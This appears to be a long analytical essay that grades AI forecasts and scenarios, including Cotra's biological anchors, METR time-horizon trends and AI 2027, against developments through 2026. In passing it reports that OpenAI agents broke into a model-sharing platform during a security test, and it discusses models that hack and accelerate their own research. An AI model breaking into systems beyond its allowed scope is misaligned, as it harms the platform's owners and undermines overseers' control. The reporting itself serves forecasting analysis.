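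Todd blames two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but Todd set many forecasts halfway between what the old and new rates implied. Todd had also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points a year. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can look flat for years and then rise quickly. A forecaster can correct this without knowing anything about how the models work.

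Some forecasts were too early. Todd found that AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right.

The largest miss concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers were asked in a survey when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important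 open problems. Under the rule that Fye and Mullins applied, the forecast would still have counted as a success if the solution had come as early as 2045. Todd, who follows the subject professionally, had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### Robots and deals came later

Brooks (2019) reproduces a long list of dated predictions that he made on 1 January 2018 and promised to review every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a year, some add "by" a later year, and a few are "not in my lifetime". Many readers thought Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was a pessimist. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the list had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He had hoped that by about 2026 a laboratory would demonstrate a robot that carries a parcel from a van into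 a house, but nobody has shown one. Robots that help elderly people wash or get out of bed are not close either.

A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" can't be proved wrong if the thing never happens, which makes such predictions look better than they are. In the summer of 2026, Brooks used *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* to settle seven of his predictions early, and six were of this kind. Those six show that he resisted the 2018 hype about driverless cars and home robots, but they give little information about when those machines will arrive.

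Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that researchers had already published. ChatGPT made language models famous in 2023, and their key paper had come out in 2017. Brooks counts his prediction as correct, though he says he had no idea the big thing would be language models. The forecast got the date right by leaving the mechanism open. But language models are deep learning on a far larger scale, and he had forecast something beyond it. He also predicted that by 2020 the press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over. Like Kaku on silicon, he expected the end of a method too soon.

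The grade for a forecast about driverless taxis can depend on whether the grader looks at function or mechanism. In 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick up and drop off passengers at places of their choice before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, now runs roughly this kind of service in several cities, but its remote staff can tell a stuck car what to do. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the promised one but have people behind the scenes. A passenger would probably say that the service arrived years before his date, while an engineer who wanted to know whether cars can manage without people could fairly say that it hasn't arrived yet.

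The list has nothing on writing software or proving mathematical theorems, where AI has since advanced fastest. Brooks may have left these out because he wrote about the fields he knew, but the omission matters more to someone using the list today than any single wrong date.

Forecasts about companies and governments also tended to come true late. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With half credit for partial hits, the predictions made from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on the industry's products and behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment.

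Benaich's team attribute the misses to timing more than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over a billion dollars training one model within a year, which also came true late. They say other forecasts, such as one about Apple, had the right trend but the wrong company. They have not published a count of each type of miss, so the claim about timing rests on examples.

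State of AI Report also grades its own forecasts, sometimes generously. *The Calls We Got Right* includes a forecast that over $100 million would go to dedicated alignment organisations. The evidence is a $450 million investment in Anthropic, which does alignment research but mainly builds and sells models. A clearer success was the 2020 forecast that attention-based networks would reach the best results in computer vision. It named the mechanism, and Google researchers confirmed it within the year. These networks were already doing well in language processing, so predicting from an existing mechanism was an advantage over a twelve-month horizon.

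Claims that AI will take over whole jobs have a poor record so far. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five claims by August. The forecast of an olympiad gold medal had come true, but the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents or become smarter than any human had all missed their dates. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't show how often AI forecasts succeed in general.

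### A forecast built on the methods of 2020

Most of these forecasters named an ability or a score without specifying the method. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, deliberately assumed the methods of 2020 in her draft report from that year, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computation developers would need with those methods to train a "transformative" model, one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody could afford that much.

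Cotra based the estimates on biology. A human brain might perform the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so learning to be an adult takes about 10^24 operations. At the high end, the nervous systems of all the animals that led to us might have performed 10^41 operations over the course of evolution. Cotra's several estimates for training a neural network about as large as the brain fall between these two. They depend on how long the model has to work before it gets feedback, because feedback after a month of work takes much more computation to collect than feedback after a second. She gave 65% of the weight to the brain-sized networks, 5% to the human lifetime, 10% to evolution, 10% to an estimate based on the size of the genome, and 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough.

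To estimate when enough computation would be affordable, she assumed that its price would halve every two and a half years and that better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a large country's GDP. Her median date was about 2050.

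Taking two and a half years for both halving times, the computation within reach, adjusted for better methods, grows by a factor of

2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) ≈ 2.5 a year

until spending reaches its limit. If the estimated requirement is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date therefore moves by less than eight years. But the gap between the lifetime and evolution estimates is a factor of 10^17, worth more than forty years, so the weights largely determine the answer. The rate at which methods improve matters too. If they had halved the requirement every year, the same thousandfold gap would close in about five years.

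Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the amount of computation a brain uses is almost no guide to what a computer needs. He also argued that whoever builds human-level AI will use methods nobody had in 2020, so the computation that 2020 methods would have required hardly matters. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky was also suspicious that Cotra's median was thirty years away, a common distance in AI forecasts. He expected AI sooner than she did.

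Karnofsky, whose organisation had published the report, replied that the method was more useful for setting bounds on the date than for picking one. There is a good argument for this. Suppose the methods of 2020 would work if somebody spent enough on them. Developers would then switch to other methods only if those were better, so the date when the old ones become affordable is roughly the latest date to expect. In the notation used earlier, P(F by T) can't be smaller than P(F by T through M). A forecast that assumes the current mechanism should therefore tend to give a date that is too late. The argument fails if the current mechanism would not work at any price, a possibility Cotra put at 10%. She had also allowed for improving methods, but as a steady reduction in cost rather than a change in how models learn.

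Her revisions have all been towards earlier dates. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had come to think that a model could meet the lower bar of automating AI research and still be transformative, and that training on short tasks might go further than she had assumed. In a 2023 discussion, her median for automating nearly all remote jobs was 13 years away. These dates aren't strictly comparable, because she was not forecasting the same event each time. Nobody can finally grade the 2020 report until a transformative model exists, but its median now looks late. Its broad mechanism, larger neural networks and much more computation, has held up.

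### How long a task AI can finish

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. These horizons are the closest equivalent AI forecasters have to a cost curve.

In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and that trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought the trend might have sped up and forecast 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed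 that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new figures in November. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Cotra's January forecast was therefore very close, and her February correction looks much too high. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because the correction was about tasks like the old ones, which METR could no longer use to tell the best models apart. Even so, she moved a good forecast a long way in response to one noisy data point.

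The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of growth, so the error matters less here than it would for a slower trend such as solar prices.

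The gap between these tasks and ordinary work is much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extending METR's figures gives a length of about 27 hours for the best models in September. Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. From June to October, the length also grew much more slowly at OpenAI than in the extrapolations.

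Naam discusses several objections, including that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. If 15% of the tasks can't be done, a model has to finish 94% of the others to reach 80%, so its measured horizon could be very short however capable it is. Still, impossible tasks seem unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. A more likely reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, while much real work isn't like that. Someone who extends the METR curve to forecast the automation of research is predicting something METR didn't measure, like the buyer who read processor speed off a curve of transistor counts.

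### Speed and route

Nearly all the measured errors are about the speed of progress, because the questions were about scores, dates and revenue. A forecast of an olympiad gold medal, for example, is graded the same way whether the model writes its proof in English or in computer code. The checks therefore show that forecasters underestimated progress on tests and mathematics, and often overestimated it on robots and the automation of whole jobs, but they can't show how many forecasters expected the right technical method.

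Developers improved their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. The models did badly on METR's new tasks of judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

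Training on checkable answers explains the uneven pattern of errors better than general optimism or pessimism does. Someone who foresaw that kind of training in 2022 could have guessed, without knowing any dates, that AI would improve early at mathematics and late at judgment. A single date for "human-level AI" cannot show that abilities improve at different times.

Reinforcement learning does not explain all of the underestimation. The predictions of Steinhardt's forecasters were already too low by 2022, two years before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI Digest's respondents had seen such models when they answered, which may partly explain their better results, though they were also forecasting only one year ahead.

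Mathematics fits the older ideas about prediction least well. Armstrong and Sotala separated "grind", progress that comes from money and effort and is fairly predictable, from "insight", which is not. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they asked how anybody could estimate when it would be solved. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 only partly fit this distinction. Almost nobody had predicted that progress, as would be expected of insight, but much of the ability behind it came from large-scale training, which is closer to grind. Todd had made a related assumption, that solving hard problems with known answers might be a long way from producing new ideas.

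Forecasters who do consider how AI progress comes about now disagree about what it implies. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, posted early in 2026, attributes much of the faster pace to developers using a growing share of their computation for reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large, but none had appeared by November 2026.

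METR's separate study of Anthropic that month suggests another cause. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to three times), and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies how AI might speed up its own development, now expects full automation of that research sooner, but still credits part of the faster progress to reinforcement learning. Progress so far is consistent with both causes. Shifting computation to a better training method stops adding gains once the shift is complete, but AI systems doing research could produce larger gains as they improve, unless a shortage of computing power for their experiments holds them back.

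## AI scenarios graded after publication

Scores and dates can't show whether a forecaster had the causes right. Scenarios give graders more to check, because their writers have to explain how one event leads to the next. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the most closely graded AI scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland were among its writers.

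AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. Clumsy agents appear in mid-2025, and AI takes over much of the company's coding in early 2026. In mid-2026 the Chinese government merges Chinese companies' AI projects. By March 2027 OpenBrain has superhuman coders, which can do any coding task its best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows by the end of that year.

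Events in the story happen sooner than at least one of its writers expected. In an August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, Lifland recalls a median forecast of 2030 for superhuman coders, while the group's forecasting model gave December 2028. Real events can therefore happen later than in the story but still sooner than Lifland forecast.

### From predictions to a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in February 2026. They estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

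One prediction can be recomputed from the published figures. The story has the best model scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software faults, from a starting point of 72%. The best real score was 74.5%, so models had covered 2.5 of the 13 points:

2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

By the end of the year the best score was 80.9%. Models had made 68% of the depicted gain, but in about nine months instead of three, so scores on this test rose at about 0.23 times the depicted speed (0.68 × 3/9).

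Other predictions are harder to turn into a single number. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the story came out. The story has the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it by October, so the rise took about six months instead of two. That suggests a third of the predicted pace, but Lifland, in comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, gives the group's figure as 44%. METR's time horizons got two grades. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

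Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within categories, such as benchmarks and revenue, and then across categories. They found that progress had been 58–66% as fast as the scenario depicted, depending on the type of average. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They trust these higher figures less because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%. The higher figures therefore mostly reflect how much hardware companies bought, while the category averages give more weight to what the models could do.

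To turn a pace into a date, the group divides the time that the story allowed by the pace:

new date = 2025.25 + (date in the story − 2025.25) / pace

| Pace | Coding automated (story: start of 2027) | Superintelligence (story: end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | late 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 0.17 | mid-2035 | 2041 |

The last row uses the February grade for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. A reviewer at Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast, and that is fair because everything after 2026 in the story depends on it. Kokotajlo replied that the low grade came mainly from a wrong starting point. The forecast had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. He said uplift then grew about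 as fast as expected, from a lower level. His defence is reasonable, but nobody can observe uplift directly, so the grade compares two educated guesses.

The formula also assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this they put the takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

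Kokotajlo's and Lifland's personal forecasts moved by more than the grading implied, since progress at 0.65 times the scenario's pace would delay automated coding by less than a year. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) records that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April both medians moved about a year and a half earlier, largely because METR's time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

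### Later gradings

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to 70–90% of the speed depicted in its scenario. Part of the rise came from dropping old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, including the SWE-bench prediction, where progress had been among the slowest relative to the scenario. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the February and August figures are not directly comparable.

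Under the scoring rule of Fye and Mullins, an event is on time if it takes at most 1.3 times as long as forecast, which means a pace of at least 1/1.3, or 0.77, of the forecast pace. The August range includes paces above and below 0.77. If coding automation arrives in August 2027, the prediction would miss the cutoff by about a month.

The group thought the story's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", had not come true. They doubted that China's government could have merged the country's AI projects without the news getting out. The gap between American and Chinese models was about seven months, close to the forecast of six. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo had put the real leader's margin at no more than two months. The group's largest numerical miss was on how much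 the public cares about AI, which hardly changed in the survey they had chosen.

METR's newer results also suggest that AI progress is behind the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo had written that, at the story's pace, models would finish three-week tasks (about 120 working hours) 80% of the time by the end of 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, even this easier measure would not reach 120 hours until about July 2027, which implies that progress is at best roughly three-quarters as fast as in the story. The comparison is rough because METR's new tasks are harder than those behind the forecast.

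All these grades except METR's measurements come from people who wrote the story. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, checked the story in April 2026, but it also had a stake because its staff had contributed to the original timelines forecast. Their forecast had been the most cautious, with a median of 2032 for superhuman coders. FutureSearch's update described the parallels with real events as unnerving but moved that median only one year, to 2031.

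By the same month, a volunteer with no connection to the AI Futures Project had graded 53 of the story's predictions. The volunteer rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as only starting to show and 9 as not yet testable. Those confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51% of all the predictions, but 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict.

The volunteer concluded that the story's dangers were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious security holes in widely used software. The volunteer matched this to Agent-2, which OpenBrain has in early 2027, and counted it about a year early. FutureSearch matched it to a passage about Agent-1, the model of late 2025, whose training in coding also makes it a good hacker. Anthropic began using Mythos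 Preview internally in February 2026, a few months after that passage is set, so whether the event counts as early or late depends on which passage the grader matches it to.

The two gradings agree on the mechanism. Anthropic's security team reported that the model's hacking ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, without training aimed at hacking. AI 2027 had described that route a year earlier.

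### Aschenbrenner's essay and Kokotajlo's first scenario

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argues in it that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that companies will build computing clusters costing around a trillion dollars, and that the United States will end up running a government AI project in a race with China.

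The two-year grading, from mid-2026, covers eight of its predictions. The grader marked three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The three on track predicted that models would outperform college graduates at knowledge work, that the combined gains from computing power and better algorithms would continue at their earlier rate, and that investment would soar. The grader runs a website that keeps the scorecard up to date and disclosed an interest in attracting visitors to it. Claude gathered much of the evidence and did most of the analysis for a separate evaluation in March. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies whose progress was being graded. I would worry less about that if someone had published a grading done by hand for comparison.

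Aschenbrenner's clear miss was his prediction that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. He expected the leading American companies' secret algorithms to give them a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind, much cheaper, and included real advances in design. The grader acknowledged that a narrower version of the prediction holds, because the best models are still closed. But the essay urges the government to guard the laboratories' secrets, and that advice depends on secrecy keeping rivals far behind for years.

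Some of Aschenbrenner's misses are small when measured in time. His essay predicted that AI revenue would reach about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March was about $60 billion. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading company's revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, a 40% shortfall would amount to a delay of only three to four months.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is older than either. It appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and describes each year up to 2026. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than the scenario described. This admission is more believable than a claimed success because it counts against the author. Other parts came true early. Kokotajlo predicted that AIs would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero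 already ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

### Function, mechanism and date

None of these graders separated function from mechanism. The table is a rough sorting of claims from the three scenarios, based on their findings.

| Claim | Did it arrive? | By the mechanism described? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that write code with little supervision (AI 2027) | Yes | Yes | About on time |
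| Hacking ability as a by-product of coding (AI 2027) | Yes | Yes | Months late or a year early |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified (AI 2027) | Not by the end of 2025 | None specified | Late |
| Leading company's revenue of $18 billion a year (AI 2027) | Yes, about $20 billion | None specified | About on time |
| Stronger models through much larger training runs (AI 2027) | Yes | Only partly | Somewhat late |
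| Officials sideline people who worry about AI safety (AI 2027) | In part | No, they blacklisted a company | About a year early |
| China merges its AI projects (AI 2027) | No sign of it | – | Due in mid-2026 |
| Open models fade (Aschenbrenner) | No | – | – |
| Highly effective AI propaganda (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Weaker than feared | – | – |

The technical claims mostly came true, some of them late. The three claims that have failed so far are about what governments, competitors and the public would do. Nine claims picked for being easy to classify can't establish a rate, but RAND's panel made a similar error in 1964, when it predicted the date of the Moon landing well and misjudged how long governments would keep paying for space travel.

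### Larger training runs

The scenarios describe few mechanisms precisely enough to test, but they do include claims about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 took 10^27 operations to train, and the company is building data centres for runs of 10^28, about 500 times as much as OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expected compute to grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, and better algorithms to contribute about as much again. GPT-4 finished training in 2022 with roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so four years of that growth in compute gives about 2 × 10^27 in 2026.

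In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that had set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. Most of the 2026 models therefore used less than a tenth of the compute that OpenBrain needed for a model a year older.

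There are several reasons not to read too much into Anthropic's statement that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. In the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, though the same thread reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't leave out a large second stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures and believes it trains more efficiently than they do. But Lifland and Kokotajlo had already guessed in February that no company had made a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

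Pretraining loss gives a closer view of what replaced the larger runs. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code, and a lower loss is better (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Epoch AI found a similar difference on its own index, where the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

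Someone who forecast in 2024 that capabilities would keep rising because each training run would be ten times larger than the last was right about the rise but, within two years, wrong about much of the mechanism. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, though older, was more accurate about the mechanism. In it, the largest run levels off at about 5 × 10^25 operations in 2024, while companies spend their money on refining existing models. Outside estimates for the largest models released by the end of that year are close to that figure, though the plateau was short.

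Compute still matters more than the size of a single run suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. In an invented example, a design change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A company that never trained large models would gain little from such a discovery, so the improvement should not be credited entirely to algorithms. Companies also spend a lot of compute on experiments that never become products. The AI Futures Project now doubts that training compute alone determines capability, which concedes much of this argument.

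The mistake also affects regulation, because lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses some capable models. He said the rules therefore did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a model-sharing platform during a security test. Anthropic now wants a threshold of 10^25 operations.

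### AI that speeds up AI research

AI 2027's main mechanism is that OpenBrain's models help improve their successors, which puts the company ahead. By the end of 2026, they make its algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast. The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

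METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration to AI. On that basis AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to the depicted 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, which would bring AI's contribution under 1.5. The argument uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

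If AI doubles the amount of research labour and nothing else changes, progress rises by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46, because researchers have to wait for their experiments. Progress doubles only if the company also doubles the compute for experiments, which it has good reason to do when its researchers are more productive. The disagreement is partly about how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI made it worth buying, AI caused the purchase, but a government could still have prevented much of the speed-up by restricting compute.

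*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress speeds up by only 15–20%, because engineering is one part of the labour and labour is one of several inputs.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) raises a more damaging objection to METR's reading. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may have come from adopting the same training method later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration.

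If AI research assistance is the cause, the rate should keep rising in 2027. Until then, the rise so far is a plausible but unconfirmed example of AI 2027's central mechanism.

### Events missing from the stories

Some of the most important events of 2025 and 2026 appear in none of the three scenarios. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for companies linked to foreign adversaries, after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models. In AI 2027, the Defense Department gives OpenBrain more contracts, and in 2027 people close to the project sideline employees who sympathise with AI safety. AI 2027 thus anticipated that concern about safety could look like disloyalty, but not that the target would be one of the leading developers.

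The scenarios also don't include leading companies publicly asking to be slowed down. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to a call by its chief executive for coordination on pacing, and describes a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company. In one ending of AI 2027 the Americans slow down, but only in late 2027, after a leak and inside a secretive project. The proposals fit poorly with a story driven by racing, though it is unclear whether they will lead to anything.

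The scenario also omits AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected coding to be AI's first great success, and mathematics is the field most like coding because a computer can check work in both. The omission does little harm to their argument, but it matters more to an investor or cryptographer who read the scenario for advance warning.

### Testing the first chapters of a longer story

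AI 2027 came out about a year and three-quarters before the turning point it forecast, and some of what it described already existed. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge this about their account of how companies train models to follow a written specification, which they call an easy prediction. Developers seldom have time to replace a method over so short a period, so a forecast that describes the current one is likely to be right. The short period therefore makes the scenario's successes on mechanism less striking and the failure of its compute assumption more so.

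A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories: things carry on normally until early 2027, and then they change enormously. Accuracy about the first does not imply accuracy about the second. Suppose someone who expects a takeoff would have given coding agents an 80% chance of spreading in 2026, and a sceptic would have given them 60%. If the agents do spread, the odds in favour of the takeoff view rise by a factor of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. Someone who gave that view a 25% chance beforehand should now give it about 31%.

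The newsletter's reviewer thought the two views would not differ much until very advanced AI existed. Lifland replied that useful evidence would appear before then, though it would need careful interpretation, and worried that people would fail to change their minds because there might be no decisive evidence. Measurements of uplift are the obvious candidate, since sceptics and believers already disagree about uplift. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

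## Writing and weighing an AI scenario

Readers usually have to decide how much of a scenario to believe long before anyone can grade it. Detail makes this harder. People often find a more detailed story more believable, but each added detail is one more thing that can turn out wrong, so it can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true.

### Why detail feels like evidence

The conjunction rule of probability is that A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow it. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the second,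 although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Asking students which statement they would bet on, with $10 to win, cut the share making the error to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the share was 36%. When the researchers left out the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided the error, so the students had apparently been judging how well each statement fitted the description.

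A scenario's details are usually linked by cause and effect, and these links mislead people in a similar way. In July 1982 the same researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding "a dramatic increase in oil prices" to a forecast that American oil consumption would fall by 30% raised the average from 0.22% to 0.36%.

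No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had not considered, in which case 0.14% was too low. At least one of the two averages must be wrong, but the experiment can't show which. Missing information doesn't explain the Linda result, because those students compared the two statements side by side. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people given a cause and an effect together tend to estimate how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, and that this higher figure raises their answer.

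Some details are more persuasive than others. In a study of 171 students, about half read that a smuggler under police investigation might have killed one of his employees, and 23% of them ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. The rest read that he might have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% of them ranked that above drug addiction. The researchers found that a motive has this effect when it explains the event reasonably, seems fairly likely in itself and is one that readers would not have thought of themselves. Good scenario writers look for details that meet these conditions.

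The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed how deep-seated these errors are. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes the argument that many of them can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities. If so, a reader of scenarios can easily avoid many of them by asking in how many of a hundred possible futures each event happens.

### Does reading a scenario change people's estimates?

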